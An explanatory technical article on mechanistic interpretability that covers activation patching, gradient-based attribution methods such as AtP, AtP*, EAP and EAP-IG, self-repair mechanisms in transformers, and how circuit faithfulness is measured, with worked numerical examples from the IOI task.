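# Gradient-based attribution in transformers: correcting for compensating behaviour and testing whether circuits are faithful

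## Circuits, ablation and gradient estimates

Gradient-based attribution methods estimate how much each part of a neural network, or each piece of its input, contributed to a given output. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A typical result is a circuit, a subset of the model's parts that researchers claim produces one behaviour.

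The direct way to find such a subset is to change the parts one at a time and see how the output changes. This takes a separate run of the model for each part, and a large model has billions of parts. Gradients, which training software already computes, can be used to estimate all these effects at once.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. At each position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a matrix turns this sum into logits. A component is any part of the model that one can change separately, such as an attention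 head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. The heads of a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own term to the stream. For position i, a head computes a query Q_i from the stream at that position, and a key and a value from the stream at every position up to and including i. With the keys stacked into a matrix K and the values into V, the head then computes, up to a constant scaling:

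```
a = Q_i · Kᵀ        attention scores
s = softmax(a)      attention weights
o = s · V           output, which one more matrix writes to the stream
```

Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights sum to one, and raising one score lowers the weight of every other position. Scores (before softmax) and weights (after it) are easy to confuse in code, but the distinction is important later because a change to a query or a key affects the output only through the scores.

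The MLP layer processes each position separately. Many recent models use a gated form, described in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025). Two matrices each project the vector up to a larger size. The layer applies a nonlinear function to one result (the gate), multiplies it by the other element by element, and uses a third matrix to project the product back down. GPT-2, the older model in many of the examples below, has an MLP without the gate.

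The model normalizes the stream before each attention or MLP layer reads it. The original layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) notes that most models now use RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square. Simplified accounts, including *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), leave out normalization to treat the stream as a purely additive channel. This omission matters for attribution because the divisor depends on the whole vector, so a change in one component's output rescales what every other component contributed.

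### Indirect object identification

The standard test case in this field is a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named the task indirect object identification (IOI) and worked out by hand how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs it. A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other.

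The usual measure of success is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". It ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, since many other words can follow "to".

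Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. One reason is that the residual stream is a sum and the logit difference is, ignoring normalization, a linear function of it, so a head that always takes one point off a duplicated name contributes +1 whatever the other heads do. Probabilities aren't linear in this way, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference also cancels out components that favour both names equally, such as those that only establish that a name should come next. But on a prompt where the model strongly prefers the wrong name, any damage that pushes the output towards uniform guessing will look like an improvement, so it's worth checking the two logits separately.

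Finding out which components matter requires a second prompt, the counterfactual input. For the example, this is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer is "John". The two prompts differ in one token, and their positions line up because both names are single tokens.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another run and measures the change in output. For one head and the pair of prompts above, it goes like this:

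1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the head's output.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the stored one and let all later layers recompute.
4. Subtract the logit difference of step 2 from the new one.

If the logit difference drops from 3.6 to 2.1, the effect of patching this head is −1.5. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the same thing formally. For a component n, an original prompt x, a counterfactual prompt x̃, a model M and a metric L, the effect is

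```
I(n) = L( M(x | do(n ← n(x̃))) ) − L( M(x) )
```

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the activation by force. In practice one averages over many pairs of prompts, which multiplies the cost.

The procedure can also run the other way, with activations from the original prompt patched into the counterfactual run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising and the earlier direction noising, and stress that the two are not symmetric. Suppose a component C needs input from both A and B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still wrong. If C needs only one of A and B, noising one of them changes nothing, but denoising either restores the behaviour, so denoising finds both. Noising therefore tests whether an activation is necessary, and it can miss components that are redundant with others. The formulas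 below all use noising.

### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation means replacing an activation to remove its information. The replacement may be zero, the activation's average over many inputs, its value on a randomly drawn input (resampling), or its value on a matched counterfactual input, and each choice removes different information.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
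|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including any constant part that later components rely on | Nothing |
| Mean over a reference set | Whatever varies across that set | Whatever is constant across it, such as the fact that a name is present |
| Resampled value | The details of the original prompt, with the details of a random one put in their place | Whatever the two prompts happen to share |
| Matched counterfactual | Only what differs between the two prompts | Everything that the pair holds fixed |

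Zero is an arbitrary value, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They used mean activations instead, which need a carefully chosen reference set. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry that information. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, and only within the same sentence template, to keep the grammar at each position constant.

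Resampled or counterfactual values have an advantage over averages because the component actually produces them on some input, while an average may be unlike anything the later layers have received. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends swapping tokens for matched ones and reports tentative evidence that some other ways of corrupting a prompt make the model behave abnormally.

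A matched pair identifies only the components that process the difference between its two prompts. In the running example, the prompts are identical up to the second clause. Heads can't attend to later tokens, so every activation before that point is also identical, and patching it has no effect. Yet the circuit of Wang and colleagues includes Previous Token Heads, which act just after the first "John". They would score zero with this counterfactual, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use them. Replacing all the names with three unrelated ones would reveal them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task, and they fix one for every example so that methods are compared on equal terms.

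### Attribution patching

Exhaustive activation patching requires one forward pass per component, and the number of components grows quickly at finer resolution. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a single 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching (AtP), which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, replaces all these runs with an estimate. Hold the original prompt fixed and treat the metric as a function g of one component's activation. Patching moves that activation from its original value n(x) to n(x̃). A first-order Taylor expansion around the original value gives

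```
g(n(x̃)) ≈ g(n(x)) + (n(x̃) − n(x)) · ∂g/∂n
```

with the gradient taken at n(x). Subtracting g(n(x)) from both sides leaves the effect of the patch on the left and its estimate on the right:

```
I(n) ≈ (n(x̃) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n
```

If a head's output has two numbers, (3, 1) on the original prompt and (1, 1) on the counterfactual, and the gradient is (0.4, 2.0), the estimate is (−2)(0.4) + (0)(2.0) = −0.8. The second number adds nothing to the estimate because it is the same in both runs and can't explain any difference between them. The gradient alone would rank it above the first number, because the model's output is five times as sensitive to it.

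The method is fast because backpropagation computes the gradient with respect to every activation in one sweep from the output to the input. Applying the formula to all components takes only one forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass on the original. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is roughly four forward passes. He estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times over patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt separately in GPT-2 XL. He calls such comparisons somewhat unfair, because in practice one would patch whole layers first and then split up only the important ones.

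The estimate is a linear approximation, so it is accurate only when the effect of patching is close to linear. Nanda found it decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Kramár and colleagues therefore use AtP as a filter, ranking components by estimated effect and then patching the top ones exactly. This exposes overestimates among the top components, but a component whose effect is wrongly estimated as near zero is never checked.

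AtP can also fail because of the choice of metric. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one output distribution is from another, is at its minimum of zero when both distributions come from the unaltered model. Its gradient there is also zero, so every AtP score is zero. For this reason, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used task metrics such as the logit difference in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

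### From components to edges

A head's output goes into the residual stream, where every later component can read it. A score for the whole head doesn't show which of them do. An edge is the connection from one component's output to a later component's input. Patching an edge changes what that later component receives from the earlier one, while all other components still receive the original output.

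Syed and colleagues applied the Taylor estimate to every edge at once and named the method edge attribution patching (EAP). The formula is short because the stream is a sum. The input h_j of component j, before normalization, contains the output a_i of each earlier component i as one of its terms. Swapping a_i for its counterfactual value ã_i on this edge alone shifts h_j by exactly ã_i − a_i. In the notation of Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, with z for the output of interest, the score is

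```
I_ij = (a_i − ã_i) · ∂z/∂h_j
```

The order of subtraction here is the reverse of the AtP formula above, so a positive score marks an edge that supports the output. Papers differ in which order they use, which often causes confusion when comparing code.

The scores of a component's outgoing edges add up to its AtP score (if both use the same sign convention), because the gradient at its output is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs it feeds. A head that supports the right answer through one edge with a score of +1.2 and works against it through another with −1.1 has a total score of 0.1, so it would appear to have little effect in a ranking of components.

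A transformer has far more edges than heads. In GPT-2 small, the senders are the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, and each head has separate query, key and value inputs. Pairing each receiver, including the final logits, with every sender before it gives 32,491 edges. Patching each edge exactly over 1,000 prompt pairs takes more than 32 million forward passes, while EAP takes 2,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes.

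### From scores to a circuit

The basic version of EAP builds a circuit by averaging each edge's score over many prompt pairs and keeping the k edges with the largest absolute scores. Some methods instead use a threshold, or a greedy search that adds one edge at a time. Whether to rank by absolute or signed score depends on the purpose. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the model's preference for the correct name, and ranking by signed score leaves these heads out.

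The next step is to run the circuit. The model processes the original prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its counterfactual value, all of them at the same time. If the behaviour survives, the circuit accounts for it. Mueller and colleagues measure how much survives with the faithfulness score

```
f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))
```

where m is the logit difference, N the full model, C the circuit and ∅ the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit reaches the same logit difference as the full model, and 0 that it does no better than the empty one.

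Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.6 on the original prompt. With every edge ablated, the model in effect processes the counterfactual prompt and gives "John" the higher logit, so m(∅) is negative, say −3.4. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.2 then scores (2.2 + 3.4) / (3.6 + 3.4) = 5.6 / 7.0 = 0.8.

A circuit with a logit difference of zero, which has no preference between the two names, still scores 3.4 / 7.0, or about 0.49. A circuit that omits the heads that lower the logit difference may reach 4.3 and score 1.1, so a score above 1 doesn't prove that a circuit is a better explanation. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit of 26 heads achieved 87% of the model's performance. They used mean ablation and measured the gap of 0.46 between the model and the circuit as a share of the model's full 3.56. Because they didn't subtract a baseline, their 87% is a different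 quantity from an f of 0.87.

Each value of f is also computed for a circuit of one size, and a large enough circuit will always score well. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues therefore computes f at many sizes and summarises the curve of f against size in two numbers, CPR and CMD.

Whether a score correctly estimates the effect of an intervention is one question, and whether the circuit built from such scores is faithful is another. Syed and colleagues ran into the gap between them early on. On a task of completing Python documentation in a small four-layer model, they compared EAP scores with exact patching of the same edges and found a weak relationship, with an R² of 0.27 and estimates about twice as large as the true effects. As estimates of an intervention these are poor. Yet across three tasks EAP recovered the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand better overall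 than ACDC, an automated search that patches edges exactly. A ranking can survive a lot of error in the scores, because only the order around the cut-off decides what goes in. (The hand-made circuits are an imperfect yardstick, as Syed and colleagues say themselves.)

Exact scores can also produce a less faithful circuit. Mueller and colleagues included exact edge patching, which has no approximation error, in their benchmark. It performed best for IOI in GPT-2 small but clearly worse than EAP on the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. This may be partly because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. A more fundamental problem is that patching measures the effect of each edge with everything else intact, whereas a faithfulness test ablates thousands of edges together. Edin and colleagues build their method on the observation that the joint effect of several changes can differ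 from the sum of their individual effects, as it does when other parts of the model compensate for a missing component (self-repair). If two heads both copy "Mary" to the output and either is enough, patching each in turn correctly gives two scores near zero, but a circuit that leaves out both heads will fail.

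## How transformers compensate for a removed component

The two heads that both copy "Mary" have real counterparts in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they called name movers, that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. They also found backup heads that do this only when the name movers are removed. This was the first known case of self-repair. Later work traced self-repair to several mechanisms, some of which don't involve backup heads.

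### Backup heads

A name mover copies almost any name it attends to. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, that name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The backup heads also copy names, but do so much less on an intact IOI prompt.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how far the backups take over. On their prompts, ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. This drop of about a tenth understates the name movers' contribution, because the combined direct effect of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. (A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to a logit or logit difference, excluding anything later components do in response.) Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times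 as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

To test whether the backups' increased output preserves the behaviour, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again while holding the backups' outputs at their intact-model values. This reduced the logit difference by 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, so other parts of the model probably make up some of the loss when the backups can't respond. The backups also responded more strongly with each additional name mover ablated, while the response of randomly chosen heads stayed flat.

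The backup heads have to react to something in the residual stream. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that when a name mover copies a name, its output makes the backups attend less to that name. Without the name mover, they attend to the name more and copy it. The signal they react to must lie mostly outside the obvious candidate, which is the direction in the stream that the final matrix turns into the logit for the right name. When McDougall and colleagues removed this direction from the change that reaches the backups' queries, most of the backups behaved much as before, but they didn't find out where else the signal lies.

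### Negative heads that relax

The IOI circuit has two negative heads, which lower the right name's logit. McDougall and colleagues studied one of them, head 7 of layer 10, on ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, this head attends back to the token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression and estimate that it accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the output.

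Copy suppression produces self-repair as a side effect. If the name movers no longer push up "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they subtract less and the logit difference partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues compared the direct effect of every later head before and after ablating the name movers, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total increase.

The later negative head, in layer 11, also compensates for the earlier one. It suppresses a token less when the earlier head has already suppressed it, so ablating the earlier head often makes the later one suppress more. Ablation can therefore understate the effect of components that work against an answer as well as those that support it.

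### Self-repair on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair beyond the narrow IOI task. They tested several model families on general training text, ablating one head at a time by resampling. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. For example, if ablating a head reduces its direct effect by 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

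Later components compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers, but the repair was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, they might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another, so that ablation improved the prediction. For some heads with a large direct effect, the size of that effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation. A fixed correction such as "ablation understates late heads by 70%" is therefore useless. The definition of repair also covers only direct effects, so these results provide little evidence about heads that mainly supply information to other heads.

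Rushing and Nanda then split the self-repair of a head into three parts:

```
self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE(ablated head)
            = Σ ΔDE(later heads) + Σ ΔDE(later MLP layers) + normalization term
```

Here DE is the direct effect, and Δ is the change that the ablation causes. The later heads include backups and negative heads like those in IOI. The normalization term is the remainder after subtracting the other two sums from the measured self-repair.

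### MLP layers that erase less

The MLP part goes back to *The Hydra Effect* (2023) by McGrath and colleagues, who used that name for self-repair. According to Rushing and Nanda, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on a dataset of factual statements and found that later MLP layers partly cancel what earlier components write, which is called erasure. They also found no clear correlation between a layer's direct effect and the effect of ablating it. Rushing and Nanda found the same with single heads, though they had suspected that the earlier result arose because removing a whole layer was too drastic.

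Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later MLP layer responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. If the head is ablated, the MLP layer has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 0.3. By the definition above, this is a self-repair of 0.7. One could object that nothing has been repaired, since 0.3 was the head's net contribution once the MLP layer's normal response is included.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the compensation to a few neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the strongest single neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. These neurons usually lowered the correct logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The neurons that do this vary by prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest for a given head on more than 16% of tokens.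 Roughly 40% of the layer's neurons also shifted a little, in both directions. It would therefore be hard to name a fixed set of compensating neurons and add it to a circuit.

### Normalization that rescales what remains

Some self-repair occurs even when no head or MLP layer comes after the ablated component. In the Pythia models, each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalization stands between a last-layer head and the logits. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair when they ablated last-layer heads.

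The cause is the divisor. Write S for the normalization factor on the original run and S′ for the factor after the ablation. For a last-layer head, the correct token's logit then changes by

```
Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE(head)
```

Components that help predict the same token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually makes the residual stream shorter. S′ is then smaller than S, and dividing by it amplifies everything that remains. If a token has a logit of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% amplification therefore offsets almost two fifths of the head's contribution.

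How often this happens depends on what replaces the activation. Rushing and Nanda tested one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. Among the tokens where the head contributed most, the ratio was above one for 91% with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which can shorten the residual stream the most, or freezing the normalization factor while ablating.

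Across many layers and models, normalization made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. This is a rough figure. Self-repair as a fraction of the direct effect becomes extreme when the direct effect is small, so Rushing and Nanda used only the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most and limited every value to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They give no comparable figure for the MLP layers or the later heads.

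Normalization explains only a small part of the backup behaviour in IOI. When Gong and colleagues repeated their measurements with the normalization factors held at their original values, ablating the backups still had a larger effect after the name movers were removed. The increase was about 80% as large as when the factors were free to change.

### Why self-repair occurs

There is no settled explanation for why trained models compensate for removed components, even though no components are ablated during training. The Pythia models show self-repair despite being trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might lead a model to develop backups. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in the Pythia models, though it was weaker.

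Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers each take the current state as a guess at the answer and improve it. On this view, several heads can do the same task, and the earliest one that does it also removes the signal that the task needs doing. Ablating that head leaves the signal in place, and a later head responds to it. As evidence, they report that the backup heads in GPT-2 small move names on other kinds of text without any ablation, and that they begin to do so on IOI prompts when they receive the input that the name movers normally read. However, heads that look up the previous token or continue a repeated sequence don't seem to have replacements. Rushing and Nanda present the idea as speculative and warn that much apparent self-repair may be an uninteresting result of putting the model into a state that no input would produce.

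### Redistribution within one attention head

The mechanisms described so far act after the ablated component has written its output. Edin and colleagues describe another, which they call attention self-repair, that acts inside an attention head when one of its attention scores is changed. Suppose a head gives most of its weight to two positions that hold the same information. Lowering one position's score makes softmax shift the weight to the other, so the head's output hardly changes.

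It also affects gradients. Let z be the output logit and g_k = ∂z/∂s_k its gradient with respect to the attention weight on position k. The derivatives of the weights with respect to the score a_j are

```
∂s_j/∂a_j = s_j (1 − s_j)
∂s_k/∂a_j = −s_j s_k                              for k ≠ j
```

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the score is

```
∂z/∂a_j = s_j (1 − s_j) g_j − Σ_{k≠j} s_j s_k g_k
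```

The weights sum to one, so 1 − s_j equals the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this gives

```
∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_{k≠j} s_k (g_j − g_k)
```

The gradient therefore depends on the difference between what position j contributes and what the other positions contribute. Even when the weight s_j and g_j are both large, the gradient is close to zero if the weight that position j loses would go to positions that contribute the same.

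Edin and colleagues state this as a proposition. Choose a small threshold ε and call a position significant if its weight is above ε. If g is the same for all significant positions, then for each significant position j

```
|∂z/∂a_j| ≤ ε · s_j · Σ |g_j − g_k|               summed over the positions k that are not significant
```

In the proof, every term that compares two significant positions is zero because their g values are equal, and each remaining term has a weight s_k of at most ε. In a real model the contributions are only approximately equal, so the gradient becomes small but not zero.

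For example, a head could have three positions with scores (4, 4, 0) and values (1, 1, 0), and output z itself.

| Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 0) | (0.495, 0.495, 0.009) | 0.991 |
| (0, 4, 0) | (0.018, 0.965, 0.018) | 0.982 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.667 |

Setting either of the two high scores to 0 lowers the output by 0.009. These two effects add up to 0.017, but setting both scores to 0 together lowers the output by 0.324, about 19 times as much.

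The gradient with respect to the weight on the first position is 1, the value at that position. The gradient with respect to the score is only 0.495 × 0.009 × (1 − 0) = 0.0045, since the term for the second position is zero. Multiplying by the change of 4 gives a first-order estimate of 0.018 for one score and 0.036 for both. The first estimate is twice the true effect of changing one score, and the second is a ninth of the true effect of changing both. Adding gradients doesn't recover an effect that appears only when both scores change a lot.

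Attention self-repair can affect components that act through queries and keys, but not a component that supplies the values, because values don't pass through the softmax. In IOI, some heads write to the name movers' queries and steer their attention away from "John". Self-repair should matter less for these heads, because attention to "Mary" and attention to "John" push the logit difference in opposite directions, which makes g_j − g_k large.

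### How often attention self-repair occurs

Edin and colleagues searched for real cases in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. For each head and each position it attends from, they took the whole set of attention weights and applied three conditions:

1. At least one weight is among the 1% most important in the model on that input, as measured by g_j · s_j.
2. At least two positions have weights above 0.01.
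3. The g_j of those positions are nearly equal, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 0.1.

Every input contained such cases, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. GPT-2 small, a smaller model than any of these, computes 14,400 sets of attention weights on a 100-token prompt. Attention self-repair is therefore widespread, but these counts don't show that most attention works this way. The counts also depend on the thresholds, which Edin and colleagues chose to get a manageable number of examples. When they varied the limit on the coefficient of variation from 0.05 to 0.2, the looser settings added cases with weaker self-repair.

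With Llama-3.2 1B on FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against documents, ablating the two largest attention scores in each case together had a consistently larger effect than the sum of ablating each alone. The reported results were similar for the other models and datasets, and for groups of three scores. The selection partly accounts for this outcome, since equal contributions imply small gradients by the proposition. But a gradient describes only very small changes, and the experiment shows that the gap persists when the scores change a lot.

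### The individual effect or the joint effect

Edin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a firing squad example from Judea Pearl's work on causality. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would kill him. If either soldier had not fired, the prisoner would still have died from the other's shot, so testing the soldiers one at a time makes both look innocent. One has to prevent both shots to find that they caused the death.

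Yet each of the separate answers is true, and for some purposes it's the right one. Someone who plans to delete the three name movers and wants to know how the model will then perform on IOI needs the figure of 0.28, measured with the backups free to respond and not corrected for self-repair. That figure would badly mislead someone who wants to know how the intact model produces "Mary", because much of what keeps the loss so small happens only after the ablation.

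A circuit analysis usually needs the joint effect, since its test ablates everything outside the circuit at once and may remove a component together with its replacements. Rushing and Nanda think the risk from underestimating a component's effect is limited in practice, because a few components matter far more than the rest and repair is incomplete on general text. Even a large underestimate therefore rarely excludes one of those few from the circuit. They add that repair can be complete or even overshoot on narrow tasks, and that components near the cut-off may be wrongly included or excluded if repair compensates for some more than others.

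Estimating the joint effect is difficult because one must specify which components change together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and the IOI case involves eleven heads at once. Edin and colleagues would estimate the joint effect when an intervention changes several interacting attention scores, and the individual effect otherwise. But the number of paths from an early component to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth, so it's hard to know which scores a change will affect. Their own method, which flattens the softmax and freezes normalization in the backward pass, assumes that every change affects all the interacting scores. They call this assumption naive and acknowledge that it may fail for some inputs and models.

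## Estimating the effect of one component more accurately

Activation patching gives a component's individual effect by definition, so attribution patching (AtP) is accurate to the extent that it reproduces that result. Self-repair doesn't count as an error here, because the individual effect includes the response of the backup heads. AtP's errors come from assuming that the slope of the output at the original activation stays the same all the way to the counterfactual activation.

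### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues focused on components with large effects that AtP estimates as near zero, because exact patching of the top-ranked components already catches overestimates. In Pythia-12B, many of these components were the queries and keys of attention heads.

This happens because softmax is almost flat when one position already has nearly all the weight. Suppose a head attends to two positions with scores 6 and 0, and the output of interest is the weight on the first. That weight is 0.998, and its slope with respect to the first score is only 0.0025. If the counterfactual key lowers the first score by 8, AtP predicts a drop of 0.02. The weight actually falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88, or about 45 times the predicted drop.

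AtP*, the corrected method of Kramár and colleagues, computes this one step exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, the estimate is

```
I(query) ≈ (s_patched − s) · ∂L/∂s
```

where s holds the attention weights on the original prompt, and s_patched holds the weights that result from combining the counterfactual query with the original keys. In the example, this gives the true drop of 0.88. A key affects the attention of its own position and every later one, so its estimate is the sum of such terms over all those positions.

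Both corrections together take less compute than two forward passes. One attention computation covers all the queries. For the keys, Kramár and colleagues give a method whose operation count grows with the square of the prompt length. Changing a single key changes only one score per query, so the method doesn't have to recompute every weight for each key, which would make the count grow with the cube.

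The recomputation still estimates only the individual effect. For the head in the previous section with scores (4, 4, 0), it gives the correct effect of 0.009 for lowering one of the high scores, whereas AtP gives 0.018. It doesn't help find the effect of lowering both, which is 0.324.

For neurons, a similar remedy that takes even less computation is to apply AtP just after the activation function. Patching a GPT-2 neuron just before or just after this function has the same effect on the output, but AtP estimates that effect more accurately after it, because the gradient no longer has to approximate the function. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 35% for neurons before the activation function and 4% after it.

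### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

AtP can also miss a component whose direct effect on the output is opposed by its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose a head's direct effect is +1.0 and its indirect effect is −0.8, so the total is 0.2. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but 25% too large for the indirect effect, AtP adds +1.0 and −1.0 to get zero, and the head drops out of the ranking.

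The second part of AtP*, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer. Each time, it sets the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, which removes every path through the layer. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates:

```
c(n) ≈ 1/(L − 1) · Σ_ℓ | I_ℓ(n) |
```

Here L is the number of layers and I_ℓ is the AtP estimate with layer ℓ dropped. The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. In a 12-layer model where the whole indirect effect passes through layer 9, dropping layer 9 leaves +1.0 and every other term is zero, so the score is 1/11, or 0.09. This is still a poor estimate of the true effect, 0.2, but it may be high enough for the head to be selected for exact patching.

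GradDrop needs L extra backward passes, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results. The evidence that it works by undoing cancellation is mixed. Kramár and colleagues looked at the three most underestimated neurons that GradDrop corrected. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation would have to be among its indirect effects.

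GradDrop's extra computation is more worthwhile when there are few prompt pairs. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair, so averaging over many pairs already reduces the problem, provided one takes the absolute value of each estimate before averaging. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP* for a single pair, the softmax recomputation alone for attention over many pairs, and plain AtP for neurons over many pairs. They tested how well each method ranks components, but not whether the estimated sizes are right.

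### Curvature along the patch

Estimated effect sizes can be badly wrong even when no attention score is saturated. To explain the weak fit of edge attribution patching on the Python documentation task, Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation of each of the most overestimated edges from its original to its counterfactual value. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off. AtP uses only the steep initial slope, so it overestimates the total change.

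Halving every score wouldn't correct the estimates, although they were on average about double the true effects. Even the best-fitting line explains only about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.27), because some paths are much more nonlinear than others.

Integrated gradients deals with the bend by taking the slope at many points instead of one. Write a for the component's original activation, δ for the change that the patch makes to it, and M for the output as a function of that activation. Then

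```
M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) · δ dt
```

This identity is exact by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, we average the gradient over S points along the path, and the estimate approaches the true effect as S grows.

Patching a single component takes one forward pass and gives its exact effect, while ten-point integration takes ten forward and ten backward passes to approximate it. Integrating separately for each component is therefore mainly useful as a standard of comparison for other gradient methods. Integration can save compute only if it is done for many components at once, which changes what the scores mean.

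### One head at a time or all edges at once

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combined integrated gradients with edge attribution patching in a method called EAP-IG, which scores every edge from the same S forward and backward passes. One version moves the activations of all the senders together from their original to their counterfactual values. Another moves only the token embeddings and recomputes everything after them. Both average the gradient at each edge over the path instead of taking it only at the start. Averaging also makes Kullback–Leibler divergence usable as a metric, since its gradient generally vanishes only at the start.

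A small example shows how this differs from integrating per head. Suppose two heads have activations a and b, both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and the output is a + b − ab. The output is 1 if either head is on, as with the two heads that both copy "Mary". Patching one head doesn't change the output, but patching both lowers it by 1.

The slope with respect to a is 1 − b. If only a changes, b stays at 1 and the slope is zero throughout, so integrating per head gives the correct individual effect of zero. If both heads change together, b is 1 − t after a fraction t of the path, so the slope is t, which averages to one half. Each head gets a score of −0.5, and the two scores add up to the joint effect of −1.

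When the heads depend on each other instead, integrating over all of them at once moves the scores away from the individual effects. If the output is ab, so that it needs both heads, patching either one lowers it by 1. AtP and per-head integration both get this right, but moving both heads together again gives −0.5 each. EAP-IG should therefore not be treated as a more accurate version of AtP for individual effects, because its scores partly reflect what happens when many components change together. This may be why its circuits tend to be more faithful than those of plain EAP.

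The straight line between the two prompts can pass through saturated regions, where the gradients are uninformative. To avoid those regions, *EAP-GP* (2025) instead builds a path step by step from the gradients. Like EAP-IG, it is meant to find better circuits, not to estimate the effect of one isolated component.

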